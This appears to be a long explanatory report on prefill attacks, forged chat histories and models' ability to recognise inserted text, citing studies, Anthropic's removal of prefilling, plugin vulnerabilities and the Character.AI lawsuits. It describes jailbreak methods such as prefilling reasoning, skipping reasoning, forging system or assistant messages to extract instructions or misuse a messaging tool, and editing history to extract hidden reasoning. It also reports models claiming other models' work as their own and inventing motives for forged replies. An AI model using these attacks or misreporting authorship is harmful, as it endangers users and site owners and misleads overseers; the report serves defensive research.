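Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In several of them, the prefill went at the start of this reasoning, and the model wrote out the harmful material there, often as orderly instructions, before refusing in its final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes. In a product that hides the reasoning, the reader would see only the refusal, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can read the reasoning too.

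GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, resisted prefills in its reasoning better than most models, complying with only 25% of requests. An attack that skipped the reasoning stage raised this to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. That loss matters less for the many harmful requests that depend more on facts than on reasoning. Prefills tailored to the model's usual behavior avoided most of the loss. They lowered the score by 4.8 points and succeeded on 92.2% of requests. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailoring raised the highest single success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and cutting the reasoning short after the prefill raised it to 83.8%.

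These figures are probably a better measure of how readily the models comply than of how dangerous their answers are. Automated judges scored the answers, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Most requests asked for general information, so the results don't show how well prefills can get a model to solve a difficult technical problem. Struppek and colleagues expect the harmful answers to be largely correct, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

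### Training models to turn back

A defense against prefills has to make the model break off an answer that has already begun. Developers can try to train the model to do this, or they can intervene while it is running.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) report the most complete success in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They gave a model a harmful request with a prefill and trained it to answer as it would have without one. After training, prefills raised the rate of compliance by 0.0% across 50 prefill attacks, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT. The model would still answer any harmful request that it already answered without a prefill. Training and testing both used ClearHarm requests and the 23 kinds of prefill that Struppek and colleagues had described, so an attacker who invents a new kind would pose a harder test.

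The same team tried three other versions of the training, which compare the model's internal states instead of its words. All three failed against prefills because they gave the model almost nothing to learn from. Kwon's work suggests this happened because these methods compare the states on the text that the two versions of a prompt share. With a prefill, that text comes before the inserted words, where the states are already identical.

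In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) address a different weakness, which is that an attack can often disable refusal by suppressing a single internal pattern. They find that pattern, block it, and train the model until it refuses without it. They then repeat the process with the pattern the model now relies on, so that it ends up with several independent ways to refuse. Across five models, the average success rate of six attacks that work through the user's prompt fell to 1.6%. That figure doesn't cover prefills. If Kwon is right that prefills exploit the model's general tendency to continue text, extra ways to refuse would help against them only when one is strong enough to overcome that tendency.

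This protection takes little computing time, but it leaves some honest users' questions unanswered. On average, the retrained models answered 88.5% of harmless test prompts, some of which were deliberately chosen to sound dangerous. Coalson and Hong report this as the best result among the robust methods they compared.

Developers can also add prefilled examples to a defense designed for another attack. *INSEP (2026)* describes a method that protects open-weight models against abliteration, an edit to a model's weights that removes its tendency to refuse. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, adding a training term for prefills to other defenses substantially reduced the harm from prefills in one that had been vulnerable to them. This is encouraging because it means a developer can guard against both edited weights and inserted words.

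*ShallowDefend (2026)* requires a model to commit to refusing, then inserts the opening tokens of a real harmful reply after that commitment to test how long the protection lasts. In models without the extra safety training, a handful of tokens removed most of the benefit. The training made a Llama model much more resistant to short insertions, with protection that faded gradually as they grew longer, but it did little for a Qwen3 model. Protection eventually declined in every case. The defense is designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, and this test shows what happens when someone can also write in the assistant's turn.

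J-Anchor, the defense from Yang and colleagues, needs no training. Just before the prefill begins, software measures how strongly the model's internal state signals refusal and harm. If the readings are high enough to suggest a risky request, the software uses them to set a target for the refusal signal. It then checks the signal at every token of the prefill, and later during the reply, and strengthens it whenever it has faded. Most harmless requests fall below the threshold, so the software doesn't intervene.

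Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor on four open-weight models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 572 harmful requests from three standard collections. They report that it substantially reduced attacks with both short and long prefills, while largely preserving mathematical reasoning and answers to harmless questions. They switched off the reasoning mode of both Qwen models, so those results don't cover attacks aimed at the reasoning stage. The larger drawback is that J-Anchor is extra software that has to adjust the model's internal states as it runs. It suits a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers, but a person who downloads the same model can leave it out.

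A host can also take the simpler approach of judging the request and ignoring how the reply begins. Kwon points out that a prefill can't affect a classifier that reads only the prompt, and many companies already run one. But the classifier still has to recognize harmful requests. Kwon's version caught every attack in a test that resembled its training data, with no false alarms on easy harmless requests. On unsafe requests with different wording, its average score was 0.49, just under the threshold for raising an alarm, and it flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

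### Anthropic withdraws the feature

Anthropic stopped accepting prefills, the simplest change available to a company that controls access to its model. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, "does not support prefilling assistant messages." From the 4.6 generation on, a request that ends with a partly written assistant message returns an error instead of a reply.

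The older guide called prefilling a "powerful technique" and said that a few prefilled sentences could vastly improve Claude's performance. The current one says that Claude has become more capable and better at following instructions, so "most use cases of prefill no longer require it." That doesn't quite explain why Anthropic blocks prefills for developers who still need them.

Safety is an obvious possible reason for the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an automated auditor that tests Claude's behavior and can still use prefills. According to a footnote, the model that scores these tests is told to discount most bad behavior produced this way, since outsiders can no longer misuse prefills. Another footnote calls an unfinished message at the end of a conversation "more powerful" than a complete message inserted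 earlier. Anthropic clearly saw a safety benefit, although these passages don't give it as the reason for the change.

There may also have been a technical reason. Newer Claude models reason before they answer, and a prefilled answer leaves no obvious place for that reasoning. A 2025 version of Anthropic's guide already stated that prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the company's name for this mode. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers can't turn the reasoning off on that model.

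The main replacement for prefills in fixed formats is structured outputs, a feature that holds the reply to a format the developer has specified. It left its test phase on January 29, a week before Opus 4.6 appeared. It works better than a prefill for JSON, because an opening brace starts the reply in the right format but can't guarantee that the rest will be valid. Anthropic suggests using an instruction in the system message to avoid a chatty introduction, and a program to remove any that still appears. It says that newer models judge requests better and that clear wording should be enough to avoid unnecessary refusals.

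To resume an interrupted reply, the developer now puts the last words of the reply in a user message and asks the model to continue. Developers used to place this text under the assistant's label, as if the model were still writing. In a user message, the text is presented as the user's report of what the model wrote. The report can still be false, but the model can treat it as something the user said.

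Developers lost exact control over the first words of a reply. A model told to begin in a certain way may follow the instruction loosely or not at all. Structured outputs don't give that control to a poet who wants a second stanza in the same meter, or to a researcher who wants to see how a model completes a particular sentence. Honest developers also lost a way around mistaken refusals, and have to rely on Anthropic's assurance that these are now less common.

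Some complained more about the speed of the change. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a developer who posts as ProAndMax objected that Anthropic had removed the feature with no deprecation period, and that people with prefills scattered through their code had no quick fix. ProAndMax published a small package that prevents the error by turning each prefill into an instruction to start the reply with those words, but it doesn't restore exact control over the opening.

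The new rule also affected people who may never have meant to use a prefill. If a program happens to send a conversation whose last message is from the assistant, the server treats that message as a prefill and rejects the request. In a post titled *Bug* on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reported that sessions with Claude ran normally for several turns and then crashed, after using up 130 credits without producing anything useful. The user suspected that Antigravity had put an assistant message last. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, fixed the same problem in April by automatically adding a user message at the end, according to its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

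Anthropic's rule against prefills applies only to the end of the conversation. Developers can still insert complete assistant messages earlier, and Anthropic found Opus 4.6 only slightly less vulnerable to those than its predecessor. Blocking prefills also doesn't show whether a model notices that someone else wrote part of its reply.

### Where prefills remain

Other companies still offer the feature. LiteLLM is software that connects programs to many companies' models. Its guide *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as providers that support the feature, but the guide's sample reply dates from August 2024, before Anthropic's change. Struppek and colleagues also noted in early 2026 that several providers' APIs allowed prefills. A provider that keeps the feature can add protection beyond the model's training by checking requests and replies with separate filters.

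Nobody can disable prefills on a model whose weights are public. Anthropic can reject them because its server inspects each request before the model processes it, but downloaded weights include no such check. Whoever runs them chooses the software and can end the transcript anywhere, including halfway through a sentence in the assistant's turn. The developer can't remove this ability from an ordinary language model, because the model writes every reply by repeatedly continuing an unfinished one. After the first token, it continues its own reply the same way it would continue a prefill.

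The developer of an open-weight model can therefore only train it to turn back after a harmful prefill, and a determined user can reverse that training by editing the weights. Versions of three recent models edited this way, known as abliterated models, gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the ClearHarm requests. The original models did so at roughly the same rate when an attacker could try every kind of prefill. Good defenses against prefills would still make misuse harder, because a prefill takes a few lines of code and leaves the model unchanged, while other methods require more work.

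## Changing what the model said earlier

A developer can rewrite a model's earlier replies as well as write the start of a new one, and some products let ordinary users edit earlier replies too. The model then continues from a record of something it never said. Anyone who reads the conversation later sees the same false record unless the product marks the edit.

Forging a conversation history requires a program or knowledge of how to alter what a web browser sends. It is mainly a security problem for businesses that put chatbots on their websites. Using an edit button takes no skill. The best-known dispute about such a button followed the death of a 14-year-old boy, when a company said that he had written some of its chatbot's messages himself.

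### How one change affects later replies

Suppose a visitor asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a sale item, and it answers that she can't. The software draws each answer from a probability distribution that depends on the conversation so far. If she changes the chatbot's answer to "Yes, we accept returns for 60 days," the next answer will depend on her version instead of the original. If she then asks how to send the item back, the model will probably explain how.

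The new answer then joins the history, so the model receives her third question together with *â*₁ and *a*₂, which both treat the return as agreed. Restoring the original *a*₁ at this point would still leave *a*₂ in the history.

To find out whether the model would have written *a*₂ without the change, someone would have to rerun the conversation several times with the original answer, because the software picks words partly by chance. Edits to tone probably affect later replies in the same way. If a user rewrites three replies to be rude, a fourth rude reply is a natural continuation.

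### Forged histories on ordinary websites

The plugin study by Kaya and colleagues is the best evidence of how exposed ordinary chatbots are to changes in their earlier messages. In August 2024, about 8,000 websites used one of the eight plugins that accept an altered history from the visitor's browser. The researchers counted these sites by searching a public archive of web pages for each plugin's code, which also turns up chatbots that no longer work. When they visited 200 sites that used any of the 17 plugins in the study, 125 had a chatbot that answered. Fewer than 8,000 sites were therefore open to attack, though the number was still in the thousands.

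The team tested forged messages by trying to extract the hidden instructions from chatbots on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the instructions directly worked 1% of the time. Adding a forged system message raised this to 56%, and adding a forged assistant message raised it to 55%. At least one of the two methods worked on 219 of the 300 sites, so many chatbots that resisted one type of forgery revealed their instructions when given the other. The researchers made no lasting changes to the websites and gave owners a way to opt out.

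Most of those instructions were lightly edited templates with nothing secret in them. Nearly all (97%) required the chatbot to refuse questions outside its job. An attacker who gets around this restriction can use a shop's chatbot as a free coding assistant, because the website's owner pays for every answer. Criminals already resell access to hijacked AI systems.

The team measured these risks on a simulated chatbot that sold water bottles. They tried to make it reveal its instructions, write a short program, and misuse a tool for notifying staff. In the tool test, the chatbot was supposed to post a brief note in one channel of the company's messaging system whenever a customer mentioned a purchase. The attacker wanted it to post a web link in a company-wide channel instead, which would be a good way to spread a fake login page.

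They ran each attack ten times on each of 11 models, with three versions of the developer's instructions, from lax to strict. Five of the models came from OpenAI, and only these accepted forged system messages. Averaged over the three versions, the attacks on those five succeeded at these rates:

| Attacker's goal | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User's message only |
|---|---|---|---|
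| Reveal the hidden instructions | 58% | 31% | 4% |
| Write computer code | 61% | 25% | 0% |
| Post a link with the staff tool | 43% | 25% | 1% |

Kaya and colleagues summarize the advantage of forging as a three- to eightfold increase in success. This is only a rough guide, because no ratio can be calculated when ordinary messages never succeeded, as was often the case. In other cases forgery was unnecessary, as with Google's three Gemini models, which misused the staff tool in all 90 runs in which the attacker sent only an ordinary user message.

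Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never revealed its instructions or wrote the program, with or without a forged assistant message. It also ignored every ordinary request to misuse the tool, but it complied in all 30 runs when a forged assistant message was added. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Stricter instructions helped only against the abuse they specifically prohibited. When the developer explicitly prohibited coding, forged assistant messages stopped working on the OpenAI models and forged system messages worked 24% of the time, down from 98% under the lax instructions. The same strict instructions did not protect the staff tool. Forged system messages led to its misuse in 60% of runs, compared with 30% under the lax instructions.

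### Why a forged system message is worse

AI companies train their models to give the most weight to the developer's system message, so that users can't override it by typing new orders. Assistant messages don't have this authority. When a forged one works, it does so indirectly, by making it look as though the model has already agreed to something. A forged system message falsifies the developer's words rather than the model's, so the model receives an order that appears to come from the person it is supposed to obey.

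The real system message is still there, but the forged one appears later in the conversation and has the same authority. Kaya and colleagues point out that the attacker only has to change one label, from "user" to "system". During training, the model learned to resist these commands under the user label but follow them under the system label.

On the live websites, however, the two kinds of forgery worked about equally well. Many chatbots also couldn't receive the more powerful kind. At the time of the study, Anthropic's and Google's models accepted only one system message, at the top of the conversation, and a second one usually produced an error. Some newer Claude models now accept system messages later in a conversation, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*.

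### What the logs left out

The conversation logs that a website's owner would check after suspecting an attack showed no sign of forgery in any of the eight plugins. The logs recorded the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker had deleted or replaced it, and they left out all system messages, real or forged.

The owner of a hijacked shop chatbot would therefore see a friendly greeting, a short question from a visitor and an answer full of computer code in the chat log. The model did write that answer, but the log doesn't contain the text that caused it. It looks as though the model misbehaved for no reason, so the owner might well complain to the AI company. With three of the plugins, the owner could find the forged messages in the AI company's records, but many small businesses wouldn't know to look there.

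The researchers told the makers of all eight plugins about the flaw in October 2024. Four replied within three days. The largest moved the conversation history to its own server by December, which fixed the problem. The second largest answered that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages." It left the flaw in place but added a log warning for any forged message it detects. At the time of the study, the others had either not replied or not fixed the flaw.

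The one fix cut the number of affected websites by about half. But the seven remaining plugins kept spreading, from about 3,800 sites in August 2024 to about 5,700 in April 2025. The most popular plugin also introduced tools in February 2025, and by April, 144 of its chatbots used them. Some appeared to use them for order lookups or password recovery, where a forged message could do more damage than getting a chatbot to write code for free.

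A visitor can sometimes get text into the assistant's turn without altering any request. Fifteen of the plugins copy text from the website so that the chatbot can answer questions about the site's products, and they don't separate the owner's text from customer reviews. Four of these plugins insert the copied text under the assistant's label, so a customer's review can reach the model as something the model said.

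This also affects other people's conversations. A forged history lasts for one chat, while a review stays on the site and can turn up whenever a customer asks about the product. Kaya and colleagues asked chatbots about existing reviews and didn't post any hostile ones. They checked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, and 13 of the chatbots gave details from customers' reviews. In the simulation, putting review text under the label for tool results was safest, and other placements made attacks up to five times as successful.

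### Detecting a changed history

The simplest remedy is to keep the conversation on a server and accept only the newest message from the browser. Kaya and colleagues also suggest that the browser could keep the history if the server signs each genuine message. The server computes a short code from the message and a secret key, then checks the code when the message comes back. A visitor who changes a word can't produce the matching code without the key.

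Signing each message separately isn't enough, because a visitor could still leave out a genuine reply, swap two, or bring one in from another chat. The model's "yes" to a harmless question could then appear after a different question. To prevent this, the signature has to cover the conversation and the message's place in it as well as the wording.

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, November 2026) compared eight families of defenses in one standard test, which covered 3,249 sessions and models from three families. The researchers sort attacks by whether the false text enters through the stored history, through documents and other material that the system treats as reliable, or through the instructions in the current prompt. They argue that this location determines whether software can detect an attack, and that what the text says matters much less.

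The software detected all 126 changes to the stored history on each model and raised no false alarms. Checks of this kind usually compare a digital fingerprint of the stored text with one taken earlier, and changing even one letter changes the fingerprint. The comparison happens before any text reaches the model, so the choice of model makes no difference. The result mostly confirms that a well-understood technique works here too.

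Defenses that look for suspicious wording flagged between 35% and 50% of harmless sessions, which would make them unusable on a busy website. Another defense keeps instructions and content in separate channels, according to where each came from. It flagged no harmless sessions, and models accepted the false text in at most 1.2% of attacks.

Attackers can get past these defenses by leaving the history unchanged. The best filters for hostile instructions blocked all the obvious ones, but when the instructions were reworded to remove the telltale signs, their success rate returned to between 47.7% and 49.5%, about the same as with no filter. An attacker can also split a false claim into several fragments that each look harmless, which none of the checks detected.

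A fingerprint also proves only that the text is unchanged. If the model made a mistake in its first answer, that answer will still pass the check. Somebody has to keep the earlier fingerprint out of the attacker's reach. A shop can use one to catch a visitor who alters a conversation, but it doesn't help the visitor if the shop rewrites the record, since the shop can replace the fingerprint along with the text.

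### The edit button on Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for talking to fictional characters, most of them created by other users. It lets users edit what a character has said. This is sensible for someone writing a story with the model, because they can correct a name or undo a plot development and the character continues from the corrected version.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned afterwards that he had spent months in what she described as a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In October she sued the company and Google, which had licensed its technology. She alleged that the chatbot had encouraged her son to take his own life and that Character.AI had deliberately made its product highly sexual and marketed it to minors.

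Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, responded that an internal investigation had found "a number of instances" in which the user rewrote the character's replies to make them explicit. According to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, he added that the user had written the most sexually graphic replies.

That may be true, but it answers only a small part of the complaint. Ruoti didn't say how many replies the boy had rewritten. His statement covers the most graphic ones, but the last messages Garcia described were affectionate and not explicit. It also doesn't address her claim that the character's general behavior had drawn her son in over several months.

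The edits also can't be fully separated from the rest of the conversation. The character's later replies continued from the rewritten ones, so his changes probably influenced text the model did generate. The character also influenced his edits, since it had already helped shape the conversation he was rewriting. A list of edited messages would show who wrote which words, but not who had steered the conversation.

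Ruoti also told CBS that the app worked the same way for users of every age at the time. A 14-year-old could make a character say things that the company's filters might have blocked, and read them under the character's name. The company offered the edits as a defense, but they also raise the question of why it let children make them.

Two months later, the same lawyers filed a separate suit for the parents of two young users in Texas. One allegation was that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a character told him it sympathized with children who kill their parents. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), a report by NPR, explains that Character.AI puts an "edited" label on any reply a user has changed. The lawyers said that none of the many chat logs cited in the suit had been edited.

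They had probably seen how the company responded in Florida and wanted to rule out the same answer. They could do that by checking each message for the label, and the company could compare the messages with its own records. Character.AI declined to comment on the suit, so the public heard only one side. The two statements don't contradict each other, because they concern different children and different conversations.

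In December 2024, the company announced a separate version of the app for teenagers, as CBS News reported. As part of these changes, it stopped minors from editing the characters' replies, though this could work only for users whose age the app knew. In October 2025, it announced that it would ban users under 18 from chatting with its characters, according to Fortune (2025).

### Where the lawsuits stand

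No court has decided how much the edits matter. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed Garcia's suit to proceed on claims of product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. Conway wasn't prepared to accept this at that stage, and called the output "words strung together by an LLM," according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

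A trial might have tested the company's claim that the boy had written some of those words, but Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, they also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." On December 2 it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. Even after the settlements, the company still faces private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators, according to The News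 International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The sale also affects the evidence. Adult users' chat histories will pass to the new owner with the app, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The announcement doesn't explain what will happen to the minors' data. In any remaining case about a child, the company's original records would be the best evidence of which messages somebody had edited.

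Users can download their own chats and edit the copies without any label marking the change. To convince an outsider that a copy is genuine, a user needs cryptographic proof from whoever ran the model.

### Labels and originals

An "edited" label is easy to add and doesn't interfere with writing. Readers can see from it that a user has changed a reply, but not whether the user corrected a spelling mistake or replaced the whole message. The label also appears only on the edited message, so the next reply looks untouched even though it continues from the change. A product could mark later replies as following an edit, but in a long story with one early correction, nearly every message would then carry a mark.

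Keeping the original text next to the edited version would settle more arguments. In the Florida case, it could have shown exactly what the character wrote and how the boy edited it. The company evidently had some such record, since Ruoti could describe the edits, but the public had only his summary.

But people edit replies to remove a home address or a medical detail, and they may reasonably expect the old version to disappear. A company that stores every original also has more private text to lose in a data breach. As a compromise, the company could keep originals for a limited time and let the user see and delete them, except where a court has ordered it to preserve them. The company would still control the evidence about its own product.

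Banning all edits would block the most legitimate uses. Developers shorten old messages to make room for new ones, add reminders or take out passwords. The plugin maker that refused to block altered messages had customers who depended on altering them. Visitors to a public website rarely need to rewrite its chatbot's replies, but novelists and programmers often need to rewrite their tools' replies.

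### Anthropic's check on earlier text

In 2026, Anthropic began rejecting some requests in which the developer has changed the earlier conversation. The feature, called preserved thinking, depends on the model's reasoning. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns that reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block" that the developer can't read. The developer's program sends the block back with the next request so that Claude can build on it.

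Anthropic now ties each block to the system message, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If any of these have changed when a developer sends the block back, the request fails with an error. The developer can instead have the API drop the affected blocks. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because dropping blocks can greatly increase the amount of text the model generates, which developers pay for.

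The purpose is to stop people from copying the model's reasoning. A strong model's reasoning is especially valuable for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Encryption alone didn't protect it. According to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the developer guide, a user who edited the conversation before a block of reasoning could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic says large distillation campaigns, some with thousands of fake accounts, commonly alter earlier turns.

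Anthropic started with new customers, because it sees the most abuse there:

| Model | Accounts created before August 31, 2026 | Accounts created since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Check applies | Check applies |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Check doesn't apply | Check applies |

The check also covers developers who use these models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't need to do anything, because the apps handle the blocks.

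On some of these models, a block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one. If someone sends it from another account, the API drops it without an error. This keeps a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it and stops distillers from moving their collected transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

A check that rejects altered history blocks some forged turns, but developers can get around it by leaving out the model's later reasoning. A developer who changes "orange" to "green" in an old reply and sends the later reasoning back with it will get an error. Anthropic's own guide tells developers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the first place the text appeared. The same steps work for changing what Claude said.

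A conversation can also pass the check if it contained a forged turn from the start. Suppose a developer writes the first assistant message by hand and then asks a question. Claude reasons about the question with the forged message in its context, and the API ties the new block to that history. After that, the check would treat replacing the forged message with an honest one as a change.

The newest answer has even less protection. The guide describes a block as tied to what came before it, and Claude's visible answer comes after its reasoning. If that description is right, a developer could alter the latest answer and send it back without getting an error. The next block would then be tied to the altered version.

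Anthropic allows assistant turns that Claude didn't write. The guide tells developers who switch between companies' models within a conversation to add the other model's turn at the end as ordinary text, which leaves Claude's earlier reasoning valid. A passed check therefore shows that nobody has changed the text before a block since Claude produced that block, but not who wrote the text. Only the developer who sent the request learns the result, so someone who later sees the conversation in a screenshot or court filing can't tell whether it passed.

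## Whether a model can tell its own words from inserted ones

A product that has no trustworthy record of a conversation could ask the model whether it wrote its earlier replies. Some current models can answer this better than chance, but they miss many insertions and can miss almost all of them when a forger imitates their style. Models also often return to their own view without detecting that anyone changed the text.

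### Detection and resistance

Suppose a model normally prefers a wildflower garden to a manicured lawn, and someone inserts an earlier reply in which it recommends the lawn. Researchers call it detection if the model says someone inserted the reply, and resistance if it goes back to recommending wildflowers.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured the two separately in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Four of the six researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their term "prefill awareness" covers whole inserted messages as well as unfinished openings.

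A model can resist inserted text without detecting that it was inserted. If it refuses to continue a speech about seizing power, it may just object to what the speech says, and it might have done the same if it had written the opening itself. A model can also detect an insertion and continue anyway. A test that only counted changed answers could not distinguish recognition from ordinary disagreement.

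### A test with harmless choices

The team used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee, to keep moral objections out of the results. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the team removed duplicates. Because a changed answer might otherwise have been chance, the researchers asked each question in seven wordings and kept it for a given model only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences, and eight models had enough for the test.

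The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model didn't prefer, in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** the start of a chain of thought that leaned toward the other option and broke off in the middle of a sentence.
- **Start of the answer:** about 25 words of a reply that had already chosen the other option.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete reply choosing the other option, followed by a user message asking for a final answer.

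Afterwards they asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 produced these results:

| Place of the insertion | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was 55% to 68%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, detecting 89% of insertions in its reasoning and 66% at the start of its answers, though it also disowned up to 4% of its genuine text. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3, detected almost no insertions.

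Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08 across models and conditions). Opus 4.5, for example, normally prefers indie video games to blockbusters. The researchers inserted an earlier reply in which it chose blockbusters, then asked for a final answer. It picked indie games because they take more creative risks and didn't mention that the earlier reply had said the opposite. A reader would probably conclude that the model had changed its mind.

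In the lawn example, which also comes from the study, Opus 4.5 corrected the recommendation by switching back to wildflowers, but its reply made the record more misleading. It explained that "my first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued," giving a motive for a forged message it had never written. When the researchers asked, it confirmed that all the text was its own.

To resist inserted words, a model also needs a view of its own to return to. Opus 4.5 was easier to sway on questions it had answered less consistently, although it detected insertions at about the same rate. If a visitor forges a shop chatbot's promise of 60-day returns, the model has no preference about returns to fall back on and can only compare the promise with whatever the shop's instructions say.

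### Better questions and warnings

Models detect more insertions when the question explains what to look for. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on earlier turns rose from close to chance to around 70% when it could reason first or received a detailed description of how such insertions work. When the question didn't mention insertion, the model did worse than with the standard wording.

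The 95% may be partly due to the test setup. The researchers couldn't write in Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put the text in a visible block marked as thinking, which Opus 4.5 rarely produces for casual questions. When the model explained why it suspected an insertion there, it pointed to odd formatting or structure 97% of the time. It might have more trouble detecting text inserted into its hidden reasoning.

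A product could also warn the model before the conversation starts. Such a warning raised Opus 4.5's detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45, but the model also moved away from 12% of its genuine earlier answers, up from 1% without it. A shop's chatbot given this warning would sometimes take back correct advice.

### What gives an insertion away

Style and preference affect detection and resistance differently. Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the inserted text while keeping its argument. In Opus 4.5, an unfamiliar style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while arguing against the model's preference multiplied them by 1.7. Arguing against its preference raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 32, and style had almost no effect. The factor of 32 is not very surprising, since a model has little reason to back away from an answer it agrees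 with. In Gemini 3 Flash, the position argued affected detection but the style did not.

Relying on style is a serious weakness in a defense because anyone who can use a model can collect some of its answers and copy their style. When the researchers gave the writer of the insertions five genuine answers from the model to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns.

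At the other extreme, the team rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of them. DeepSeek V3 flagged 0.0% in more than 2,000 trials, so it would apparently accept almost any earlier message as its own.

More serious subjects made the models more resistant to inserted reasoning but no better at detecting it. On 331 questions about ethics and the conduct of AI systems, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. One inserted reply argued that it was wrong to wake a niece for school because she needed her sleep. Opus 4.5 reversed this but treated the forged argument as its own mistake, saying its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree."

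Longer, more realistic transcripts contain other clues, some unrelated to who wrote them. On a set of programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work that had succeeded than work that had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything it was shown, including most of its own successful work, but a more detailed question raised its balanced accuracy on these tasks from 54% to 86%.

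Formatting was another clue. The testing software had added hidden tags to some saved messages from GPT-5.2. The normal viewer hid them, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for saying it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat logs and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on programming tasks, so some of its correct answers had depended on the tags.

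Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts in which an AI agent had done something seriously harmful. This was the highest detection rate outside the preference test, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5 really behaving that way, so they couldn't tell whether it recognized the insertions or would disown any bad behavior.

In a further test, the team replaced single assistant messages in 198 conversations from public collections and asked 14 models about them. Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced message and one original, it would rate the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, the models almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did, so developers who want a model's opinion have to ask for it.

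### Recognizing its own writing

Researchers disagreed for several years about whether models can recognize text they wrote. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a passage and which of the ten had written it. Most did about as well as guessing on the second question, and they tended to credit well-known model families regardless of the real author. Other studies found clear signs of recognition.

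In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trace much of this disagreement to how each study posed the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Some trials showed the model two texts and asked which was its own, while others showed one text and asked whether the model had written it. The text appeared either in the user's message or under the assistant's label.

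Models tended to claim the better text. They did very well against weaker models, whose writing was worse, and fell below chance against stronger ones. To separate recognition from this habit, the team fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = *α* + *β* × (rating of the tested model − rating of the other author)

The ratings come from people's votes on which model answers better. The term *α* is the accuracy expected when both models are equally good, so that differences in quality can't help. Averaged over the models, it was about 60% for pairs of texts and 52%, barely above chance, for a single text under the assistant's label. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 79% on pairs under that label and 54% on single texts.

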